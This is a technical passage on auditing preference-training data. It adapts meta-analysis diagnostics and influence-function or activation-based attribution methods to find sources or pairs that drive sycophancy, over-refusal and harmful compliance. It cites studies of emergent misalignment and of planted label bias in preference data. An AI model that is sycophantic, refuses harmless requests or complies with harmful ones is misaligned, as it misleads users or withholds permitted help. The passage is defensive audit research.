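No published study appears to have applied the diagnostics of meta-analysis by name to a preference mixture, so the procedures in this section are a proposal. The nearest precedents analyze other kinds of data. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) treats 126 configurations of software-writing agents as 126 studies and pools them in a random-effects model. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026) pools comparisons of brain-signal classifiers from 20 datasets and refits the pooled model without each dataset in turn, but each dataset is a separate test of the classifiers, not part of a mixture used to train one model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a few preference votes can change which language models lead a ranking, but those votes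 are used to rank finished models, not to train them.

Developers already retrain models with and without particular datasets, usually to raise benchmark scores. They could use meta-analysis to judge whether a difference between such runs is larger than both chance and the ordinary differences between sources would produce.

### From studies to sources

| Meta-analysis | Preference mixture |
|---|---|
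| Study | Source |
| Effect | Change in a behaviour from the SFT checkpoint after training on one source |
| Sampling variance | Variation across training seeds and test prompts |
| Pooled estimate | Behaviour of the model trained on the whole mixture |
| Estimate without one study | Behaviour of a model retrained without one source |

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the pairs. Let $B_0$ be the rate of a behaviour at the SFT checkpoint and $\bar B_s$ the mean rate over $r$ models trained on source $s$ alone, each with its own seed. With $m$ test prompts, the effect and its approximate variance are

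$$y_s = \bar B_s - B_0, \qquad v_s = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}$$

Training with more seeds shrinks only the first term of the variance. An over-refusal rate of 5% on 250 harmless prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points from the choice of prompts alone, however many models the auditor trains. If all the models answer the same prompts, much of that error cancels when the auditor compares two of them. Any error in $B_0$ shifts every source's effect equally, so it cancels when the auditor compares sources.

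Published error bars often reflect only the choice of prompts. Blank and colleagues found a 31.6% sycophancy rate after DPO, with a margin of 0.9 points that does not include variation between seeds. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes its spreads of 0.3 to 1.8 points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on capability tests, as standard deviations over three seeds. But its spreads for GPQA, a science test with 1,192 questions in the version leaderboards use, match what the choice of questions alone would produce, so they may not measure variation between seeds.

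Safety measures can vary much more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions five times, changing only the random seed. In the worst case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests across the five runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. Some of that variation came from randomness in how the model answered, which an auditor can remove by making the model always choose its most likely next word.

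### One model per source

In the design closest to an ordinary meta-analysis, the auditor trains a separate model on each source to find anomalous sources. Every run starts from the same SFT checkpoint and uses the same settings and number of preference pairs. Repeating the runs with several seeds gives an effect and a variance for each source, from which the auditor can compute $Q$, the between-source variance and the deleted residuals, as for any set of trials.

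Using the same number of pairs from each source matters because a large source would otherwise look anomalous next to a small one with the same content. Blank and colleagues trained models on random subsets of one source, the delta-learning part of the OLMo 3 data. Sycophancy rose from 12.5% at the SFT checkpoint to 14.3% after training on 10,000 pairs, 27.3% on 50,000 and 33.0% on 100,000.

In a hypothetical audit, we train models on each of six sources separately, using four seeds per source. The standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, so each source's mean has a standard error of 0.75 points.

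| Source | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sycophancy (points) | +4 | +6 | +3 | +24 | +5 | +2 |

$Q$ is 610, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Without source D, it is still 17.8, compared with 4. This remaining variation isn't alarming, because developers combine datasets that teach different things, and with enough seeds almost any set of sources will fail a test of whether their effects are identical. The deleted residual is more useful because it allows for this ordinary variation. Sources A, B, C, E and F have a mean effect of 4 and a between-source variance of 1.9. Compared with these five, source D has a deleted residual of 11.5, far beyond the limit of 2.8 for six equally precise results.

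Model developers have run the training half of this design. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained two base models with DPO on each of five public preference datasets and compared the resulting models on general benchmarks and coding tests. An auditor would also need to test for refusals, sycophancy and harmful compliance, repeat each training run with different seeds, and make the datasets equal in size.

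Training a model on one source alone doesn't reveal how that source affects a model trained on the whole mixture. Source D's pairs might make up too little of the mixture to change anything, or another source might cancel their effect. To find out, the auditor has to remove data from the full mixture and retrain.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Leave-one-source-out finds dominant sources if it includes a control for the amount of data removed:

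1. Train on the full mixture with several seeds.
2. Remove one source and retrain from the SFT checkpoint with the same number of seeds. Repeat for each source.
3. For each source, put its pairs back and remove equally many random pairs from the whole mixture instead, with a new draw for each seed.
4. Subtract the rate without the source from the rate without the random pairs, and divide by the standard error of the difference.

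Suppose the auditor does this for the six invented sources, with four seeds per arm (an arm is a set of runs on the same kind of data). The results for source D are:

| Training data | Sycophancy, mean of four seeds |
|---|---|
| Full mixture | 32% |
| Without source D | 18% |
| Without as many random pairs | 31% |

Source D's influence is 14 points, and 1 of those points comes simply from training on less data. The other 13 are specific to the source. With a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points in each arm,

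$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{4} + \frac{1.5^2}{4}} = 1.06, \qquad z = \frac{31 - 18}{1.06} \approx 12$$

Six sources and three behaviours make 18 tests, so the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for $z$ from about 2 to about 3. Source D's $z$ is still far above it.

The design is much less likely to detect small effects. A source is flagged only if the measured difference reaches about 3.2 points, so a source with a true effect of that size would be flagged only half the time, and smaller effects would usually be missed. The true effect has to be about 4.1 points for an 80% chance of detection. An auditor who flags nothing has therefore ruled out only large effects.

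These figures assume the seed standard deviation is known, but four runs are far too few to estimate it well. If the auditor estimates it from only the two arms being compared, the limit for $z$ rises to about 4.9. Pooling the spread over all the arms lowers the limit to 3.2, if every arm varies about equally. If the true standard deviation were 4 points, as in Fraser and colleagues' worst case, only differences above about 8.5 points would pass.

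The example takes 52 runs: 4 on the full mixture, 24 without a source and 24 with random removals. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect would require 17 seeds per arm, or 221 runs. Auditing the OLMo 3 data by its 23 prompt datasets would take 188 runs with four seeds per arm. An auditor can skip some of these runs because a random removal depends only on the number of pairs removed. Random removals of five sizes, with a curve drawn through the results, could replace the 23 separate controls and reduce the total to 116.

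The control is less informative for very large sources, because random removal also deletes pairs from the source under study, in proportion to its share of the mixture. The control arm keeps 95% of a source that supplies 5% of the pairs, but only 40% of a source that supplies 60%, so for the larger source the two arms differ less than the auditor might assume.

Developers have used versions of this design for other purposes. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes leaving out each of seven instruction-tuning datasets in turn, finding that two affected performance most, and adjusting the final mixture accordingly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) includes the control, comparing the effect of removing suspicious pairs from the OLMo 2 preference data with that of removing the same number of random pairs.

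### Three behaviours in one distance

Testing each behaviour separately can miss a source that changes several of them slightly. Cook's distance offers a way to combine them, since it can measure the shift in several estimates at once. Jones, Campbell and Liu (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models*, give a version for deleting a whole group, such as all the pupils of one school. For a preference source it could take this form:

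$$C_s = \frac{1}{3}\, d_s^{\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1} d_s$$

The vector $d_s$ holds the differences in sycophancy, over-refusal and harmful compliance between random removal and removal of source $s$. The auditor estimates the covariance matrix of these differences, $\hat\Sigma$, from the spread between seeds. This is a better choice here than the covariance of the full-data estimate, which Jones and colleagues use, because both arms have their own training noise.

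The matrix also accounts for correlations between behaviours. Runs that refuse slightly more tend to comply with harmful requests slightly less, so suppose these two behaviours have a correlation of −0.6 across seeds. Compared with random removal, removing source C lowers over-refusal and harmful compliance by 2.5 points each and leaves sycophancy unchanged. Each of the two differences has a $z$ of 2.4, below the limit of 3. But $C_s$ is 9.3, above the limit of about 4.8 for six sources and 52 runs. Source C was making the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which raised both rates, and random variation between seeds rarely moves both in the same direction.

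If removing the source had instead lowered over-refusal by 2.5 points and raised harmful compliance by 2.5, $C_s$ would be only 2.3, because changing the random seed alone produces this ordinary trade-off between caution and compliance. The distance has no sign, so the auditor must check the three differences to see which behaviors a flagged source raises or lowers.

### Random subsets of sources

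Neither design can deal with masking. Suppose sources B and E both teach the model to refuse too much:

| Sources in the mixture | Over-refusal |
|---|---|
| B and E | 15% |
| E without B | 14.5% |
| B without E | 14.5% |
| Neither | 6% |

Removing either source alone changes over-refusal by 0.5 points, which is half a standard error with four seeds. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about 260 seeds per arm, and the auditor would still miss the 9-point drop from removing both sources. Removing sources in pairs would reveal that drop. This would require 15 more arms for six sources and 253 more for 23 sources, not counting random controls.

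A GOSH plot solves the same problem in meta-analysis by refitting the model to many subsets of the studies. Its counterpart here is to train on many subsets of the sources and regress the behaviour on which sources each subset contained:

$$B = \mu + \sum_s \beta_s x_s + \sum_{s<t} \gamma_{st}\, x_s x_t + \varepsilon$$

The indicator $x_s$ is 1 if the subset includes source $s$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_s$ is the effect of adding source $s$ when no other source is present, and $\gamma_{st}$ is the extra effect of having sources $s$ and $t$ together. For B and E, this interaction is 15 − 14.5 − 14.5 + 6 = −8 points, which is negative because the second source adds almost nothing once the first is present.

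Six sources have 63 non-empty subsets, so the auditor could train one model on every subset with only 11 more runs than in the leave-one-out example. Each run would provide information about all six sources. Source B changes over-refusal by 8.5 points in the half of the subsets that lack source E and by 0.5 points in the other half, so its average effect is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. The interaction between B and E has a standard error of about 0.75, so both effects would be obvious. A histogram might be enough to show them. If the other sources don't affect refusals, the 15 models trained without B or E would cluster around 6% and the other 48 around 14.5 to 15%.

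With many more sources, the auditor has to train on a sample of the subsets. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of regression for single training examples. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures, and the regression's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of classifiers trained on new random subsets. Each classifier took only 17 seconds to train. A language model takes far longer, but a regression on sources has far fewer coefficients to estimate than one on single examples.

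The closest test of the idea on language models comes from Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*. In 751 training runs, they divided a fixed total of 6,000 examples equally among varying sets of task types, such as definitions and multiple-choice questions, and measured accuracy on a task type left out of training. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their results show that the regression can work for accuracy, but not that it works for preference pairs or safety behaviours.

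A regression with one coefficient per task type explained 77% and 75% of the variance in unseen mixtures on the two main models. Adding all pairwise interactions raised this to 84% and 85%. In a third setting, with a different set of texts and about a tenth of the test items, adding the interactions lowered the variance explained from 56% to 52%, because the data could not support so many coefficients. Predictions recorded before training new mixtures were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for a baseline that predicted no change. An auditor could check a regression on preference sources in the same way.

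Siboni and Rostami found that 24 randomly chosen runs were almost as good as the full set for choosing a mixture. In an audit of six sources, 24 runs are enough to estimate one effect per source but hardly enough to estimate interactions, because the 15 pairs bring the full equation to 22 coefficients. The auditor can still find masked sources without the interaction terms. In the example, a balanced set of 24 runs would give source B an average effect of 4.5 points with a standard error of about 1.0, so it would still pass the corrected limit. The auditor could then train a few more models with and without B and E to measure the interaction. More sources need more runs, and *Olmix* (2026), on mixtures of 6 to 24 pretraining domains, found that the number of runs needed also depends on the type of regression.

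One ambiguity remains however many models the auditor trains. The number of sources in a subset, $d$, is the sum of the indicators, so for any constant $c$

$$\sum_s (\beta_s + c)\, x_s + (\gamma - c)\, d = \sum_s \beta_s x_s + \gamma d$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of having one more source of any kind. The two sides give identical predictions, so no regression can separate the effect of having more sources from the average effect of the sources themselves, as Siboni and Rostami prove. The differences between sources are still safe to interpret, but if all six sources appear to increase over-refusal, the cause might only be training on more kinds of data.

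### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a pooled estimate, which is a weighted average of study results, a trained model isn't a weighted average, although it sometimes behaves like one. When Blank and colleagues trained on the two large parts of the OLMo 3 data separately, sycophancy was 38.1% with the delta-learning part and 21.1% with the GPT-judged part. The average of the two, 29.6%, is close to the 31.6% of the full mixture, while adding the two increases would have predicted 46.7%. In the invented over-refusal example, by contrast, no fixed weights could account for all four rows.

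DPO itself gives a reason to expect this. Write $u$ for the margin, the scaled difference in log-ratios inside the DPO loss. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla\big(-\log \sigma(u)\big) = -\sigma(-u)\, \nabla u$$

At the start of training the margin $u$ is 0 and the factor $\sigma(-u)$ is 0.5. If another source has already pushed the margin to 3, the factor is 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on the model. Masking works differently in meta-analysis, where removing one of two extreme trials out of seven still moved the mean from 5.6 to 4.0. The shift went unnoticed because the other extreme trial had inflated the variance. Removing one preference source may barely change the behaviour itself, so a better estimate of the variance would not reveal that source's influence.

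The order of the examples can also affect the results. Siboni and Rostami changed only the order of a set of examples and found that accuracy changed when the set included a harmful task type. Auditors should therefore reshuffle the pairs for each seed, so that they don't mistake an effect of one order for an effect of a source.

Meta-analysis also assumes that studies are independent, while preference sources often share prompts and generating models. Dividing the data by generating model is especially awkward because each pair has two generating models. Goodfire removed every OLMo 2 pair in which either response came from one of four suspected models in a pool of 20. If all 20 had contributed equally and at random, this would have removed 37% of the data, although the four models are only 20% of the pool. An auditor who suspects a shared generating model should remove it from all datasets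 at once, as with clustered results in meta-analysis.

There may also be too few sources for the residuals to work. The OLMo 3 data have only three labelling procedures. With three equally precise results and a large between-source variance, the 5% limit for a deleted residual is 12.7, because the auditor has to estimate the ordinary variation from two sources. Leave-one-source-out avoids this problem by comparing each source's effect with the variation between seeds, but it tests only whether a source matters more than random pairs do, not whether it is unusual among sources.

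Finally, removing a source shortens training, whereas deleting a study leaves the others unchanged. With half the pairs, there are half as many updates, and the learning rate falls to zero sooner. The random control shortens training by the same amount, so the two arms remain comparable. Another option is to keep the length fixed. *More with Less* (2026) removed sources from the training data of a model that interprets satellite images, but kept the number of training samples and steps constant. Pairs from the remaining sources then fill the gap, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing a source instead of removing it.

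These choices let an auditor try different analyses until one gives a striking result. Havranek and colleagues recommend that meta-analysts specify their treatment of outliers in advance and report the main finding with and without it. Preference auditors should also decide in advance how to divide the data into sources, which behaviours to measure and how many seeds to use, because each further way of dividing the data adds another set of tests.

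### Cheaper runs

Few auditors can afford 52 full training runs, so most will need substitutes. Any substitute can miss an effect that full training would show.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that an auditor trains while the original model stays fixed. All of Siboni and Rostami's runs used them, and 24 runs on a 32-billion-parameter model took about 22 GPU-hours. An adapter restricts how the model can change, so a source could have a smaller or different effect than it would in full training. To guard against this, an auditor can first train an adapter on the full mixture. If the adapter doesn't reproduce the increase in sycophancy or refusals that full training causes, it can't be used to find the source.

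Smaller models carry a similar risk. The effects that Siboni and Rostami measured on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 with those on the 32-billion-parameter model. But only 11 of 21 effects kept the same sign at all five sizes and on a model from another family, and the 8-billion-parameter model agreed least with the largest one. A behaviour may also be missing in a small model. When Blank and colleagues challenged the models' correct answers, Qwen3-0.6B changed 0.6% of them and Qwen3-32B changed 13.6%.

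Using a sample of each source saves time but can make a dominant source look harmless. The full delta-learning source raised sycophancy by 25.6 points, while a sample of 10,000 pairs, 8% of the source, raised it by 1.8 points. With four seeds and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the auditor would probably have missed the smaller effect. Sampling can also make a source look more important than it is in the full mixture, because two reduced sources may no longer saturate the behaviour and so mask each other's effects less.

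Developers of large models routinely accept such risks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using smaller models and shorter runs to test each data source for midtraining, a stage between initial training and fine-tuning. In each trial, half of the data came from an established mixture and half from the new source. Including the established mixture allows some interactions between sources to appear, but every new source gets a 50% share that it might never have in the real mixture.

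The substitute that takes the least compute requires no new training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) passes samples from each dataset through a finished OLMo 3 model and measures how far the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with sycophancy. It reports a mean score and 95% interval for each dataset, such as 0.092 (0.085 to 0.098) for one summarisation dataset and 0.047 (0.035 to 0.059) for a set of preference pairs. The intervals reflect only the choice of samples. This method doesn't measure how a model would change after training on the dataset, so a high score is at most a reason to include that dataset in the retraining runs.

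## How do influence functions and other attribution methods score single preference pairs?

Retraining a model without one preference pair shows almost nothing about that pair's effect, because changing the random seed alters the model's behaviour far more. Attribution methods therefore use a trained model's gradients or activations. The best known is the influence function, which Hampel introduced in statistics in 1974 and Koh and Liang brought into deep learning in 2017 (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023).

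### Giving one pair slightly more weight

The derivation starts from a model whose parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $N$ pairs. If one pair, $z_k$, gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift slightly:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k,\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

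$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z_k,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_k,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction around the minimum. Now let $\phi(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour. By the chain rule, the influence of the pair on the behaviour is

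$$\mathcal{I}_\phi(z_k) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The pair's gradient points in the direction that increases its own loss, and the minus sign reverses it because training moves the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian converts the reversed gradient into a parameter change, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where the other pairs constrain the parameters. The gradient of $\phi$, or query gradient, then gives the effect of that change on the behaviour. A positive score means that more weight on the pair increases $\phi$. Removing the pair corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in $\phi$ is $-\mathcal{I}_\phi/N$.

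The six invented trials show how accurate the approximation can be. With equal weights, their pooled mean of 4 minimises the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - y_i)^2$, so the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the sixth trial is $4 - 15 = -11$. Its influence on the mean is therefore 11, and the predicted effect of removing it is $-11/6$, or about $-1.83$. The true change was $-2.2$, so the prediction is $(N-1)/N = 5/6$ of the correct size. With hundreds of thousands of examples this gap would be negligible, but neural networks cause larger errors for other reasons.

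The behaviour $\phi$ has to be differentiable. An over-refusal rate isn't, because it comes from counting answers, so auditors use a smooth substitute, such as the log-probability of a particular refusal or the model's loss on a small set of example pairs.

### The score of a preference pair

The gradient of a pair's loss, $-\sigma(-u)\nabla u$, has the same form for reward models as for DPO. Only the gradient of the margin $u$ differs:

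$$\nabla u = \nabla r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\phi(x,y_l) \quad \text{(reward model)}$$

$$\nabla u = \beta\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) \quad \text{(DPO)}$$

The frozen reference model drops out of the DPO gradient, though it still affects the size of $u$. If the measure of behaviour is the average loss on a validation set $V$ of preference pairs, the influence of training pair $k$ becomes

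$$\mathcal{I}_V(k) = -\,\sigma(-u_k)\,\Big(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j\in V}\sigma(-u_j)\,\nabla u_j\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla u_k$$

A negative score means that the pair lowers the validation loss, which helps the model rank the validation pairs correctly, and a positive score means that the pair does harm. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses $\nabla u_k$ and therefore the score's sign. Some papers leave out the minus sign at the front of the formula, so positive scores mark helpful pairs, and an auditor who overlooks this will remove the most helpful pairs.

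The factor $\sigma(-u_k)$ shrinks a pair's score when its margin is large, just as it weakens the pair's effect in training. The factor stays large for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, which helps to find mislabelled pairs that the model hasn't fit. But a pair that changed the model early in training can have a large margin by the end, so its score may be close to zero despite that earlier effect.

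Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the DPO scores identify useful pairs. They trained two models of about a billion parameters or less on 5,000 pairs, using 3,000 others as the validation set. They then divided the training pairs into thirds by score, with high scores marking helpful pairs, and continued training on each third separately. The middle third worked best. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking 300 test pairs. The highest third lowered the loss on those pairs at first, then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with a few pairs gaining very large margins at the expense of many others.

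The two ends of the ranking can therefore contain different problems, and the most "helpful" pairs may just be those most like the validation set.

### Getting around the inverse Hessian

A Hessian has one row and one column for every trainable parameter. For a reward model with 42 million trainable adapter weights, that is about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries, which would take up 7 petabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. It may also not be invertible, so methods usually add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

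Early methods used iterative algorithms to solve for the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient without building the matrix. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) still does this with the conjugate gradient method to filter noisy pairs from reward-model data. According to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), such solutions become compute-intensive as models and datasets grow, and a random estimate that takes less computation can be unreliable in deep networks.

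EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the matrix. It ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs $a$ as independent of the gradients $g$ at its outputs. Each layer's block of the Hessian then splits into two small matrices:

$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes G, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad (A\otimes G)^{-1} = A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$$

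Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a Hessian block of 281 trillion entries, but $A$ and $G$ together have only 34 million, and a computer can invert them separately. The eigenvalue correction then replaces the values from the simple product with the curvature measured along the main directions of this approximation. The method made it possible to compute influence for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

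EK-FAC still needs a gradient for every training example. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. They cut this to 7.5 hours by using lower precision, processing gradients in batches and computing the scores on a model with 160 million parameters. Setting the Hessian to the identity matrix still leaves the gradients to compute. Zhang and colleagues did this and needed about ten hours to score 5,000 pairs on a model with a billion parameters. Their substitute score, which took five minutes, combines the pair's margin with the difference between its loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set. Both terms need only forward passes. The pairs it selected overlapped by about 70 to 78% with those selected using gradients.

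TRAK, a method from 2023, makes the gradients smaller. It multiplies each gradient $g_i$ by the same random matrix $P$, which shrinks it from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The curvature then comes from the compressed gradients themselves:

$$\tilde g_i = P^\top g_i, \qquad \text{score}(q,k) \propto \tilde g_q^\top \Big(\sum_i \tilde g_i \tilde g_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \tilde g_k$$

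The matrix in the middle has only a few thousand rows, so inverting it is easy. TRAK also averages the scores over several trained models to reduce noise. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including TrackStar, which uses a similar correction for language models.

LESS, from 2024, leaves out the Hessian. Goodfire adapted it to DPO by training an adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the pairs and saving several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method computes every pair's DPO gradient, rescales it the way the Adam optimiser rescales its steps, and projects it to 8,192 dimensions. A pair's score is the similarity between its gradient and those of the validation pairs, averaged over the checkpoints. Using several checkpoints helps the score include some of the influence of pairs that mattered early in training. Goodfire used validation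 pairs with a harmful answer marked as chosen, so a high score here means a pair promotes harmful compliance.

### Comparing activations

Other methods avoid most or all of these gradients by comparing activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation over response $y$ to prompt $x$. Goodfire computes two vectors, both with the SFT checkpoint:

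$$b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[a(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad p = a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)$$

The behaviour vector $b$ captures how the model's answers changed during DPO on $K$ prompts that show the unwanted behaviour. The pair vector $p$ captures how the chosen response differs from the rejected one. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score} = \cos(b,p) = \frac{b^\top p}{\|b\|\,\|p\|}$$

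A score near 1 means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new answers differ from the old. A negative score means the pair trains the model in the opposite direction.

Goodfire built $b$ from 150 harmful requests with added formatting instructions, which the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO model fulfilled. To check $b$, Goodfire added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while the checkpoint was answering. The checkpoint then complied with harmful requests far more often, but only when they included a formatting instruction, which was the pattern DPO had introduced. When many pairs were removed from the OLMo 2 preference data, removing the highest-scoring pairs reduced this behaviour more than removing pairs selected by LESS.

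The cosine does not estimate the effect of training on a pair, because it does not account for whether the model already prefers the chosen response or whether training on other pairs would have the same effect. An auditor also has to know in advance which behaviour to look for, because $b$ comes from examples of it.

### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connected activation methods to influence functions. When the query is a single test answer, they argue, the scores often favour training examples that share its words instead of its meaning. They therefore replaced the test answer's loss with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

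$$f_v(x) = v^\top a(x), \qquad \mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The vector $v$ is a direction representing the concept, such as "evil" or sycophancy. It can come from a linear probe (a simple classifier on activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features). Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign.

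They then simplify the score step by step until no gradient remains. Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$, and the part of the training example's gradient that passes through this layer is $J_{\text{train}}^\top \nabla_a\mathcal{L}$.

1. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves $-v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top \nabla_a\mathcal{L}(z)$.
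2. Replacing the product $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v^\top\nabla_a\mathcal{L}(z)$.
3. Training pulls the activations away from those of the model's own answer $y'$ and towards those of the training answer $y$. Using this difference in place of the negative gradient gives the projection difference, $v^\top[a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$.
4. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$.

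This is why Kowal and colleagues call probe scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation shows what the simple scores leave out, but it doesn't bound the error. The second step, which sets the product $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ to the identity, is especially drastic. This product describes how far a change learned on one text carries over to another, so the step assumes that every learned change transfers fully. Goodfire's pair vector has the same form as the projection difference, with the rejected response in place of the model's own answer.

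Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad: extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed different shares of the data, retrained, and had a language model score the retrained models for evil and sycophancy.

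For evil in the Qwen model, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10 to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1% after training on the full dataset and around 10% after training on a selected subset. The simpler methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions. On the maths mistakes, which have little obvious connection to evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, as expected if the second step of the derivation is the weak one.

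| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the inverse Hessian.

The same methods worked on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which roughly 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well Concept Influence works on preference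 pairs.

### Finding planted label bias

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test on preference data in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They planted biased labels in a human preference dataset and checked whether influence scores could identify them.

Each experiment used 15,000 training pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. To simulate annotators who favour long answers, the researchers took a fifth of the pairs and swapped the labels wherever the shorter response was chosen, which changed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers swapped the labels where the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels. The sycophancy ratings are rough. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.56, only slightly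 below the 0.62 between two human raters.

They then trained a reward model on each dataset by fine-tuning an adapter on Llama-3-8B, and computed every pair's influence on a validation set without the bias. The validation set for length was *Concise*, 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response. The set for sycophancy was *Less Sycophantic*, 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic. A high score meant that a training pair raised the loss on the validation pairs.

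To approximate the inverse Hessian, they used DataInf, which replaces the inverse of an average matrix with an average of inverses, one for each training pair. Each of these inverses has a simple formula, so the calculation reduces to dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, flipping signs at random and summing the entries within 65,536 bins. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected the bias about equally well.

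The comparison also included two scores based on the reward model's uncertainty about a pair (confidence and entropy) and two based on how far a pair's activations lay from those of the validation set (Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours).

| Method | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
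| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

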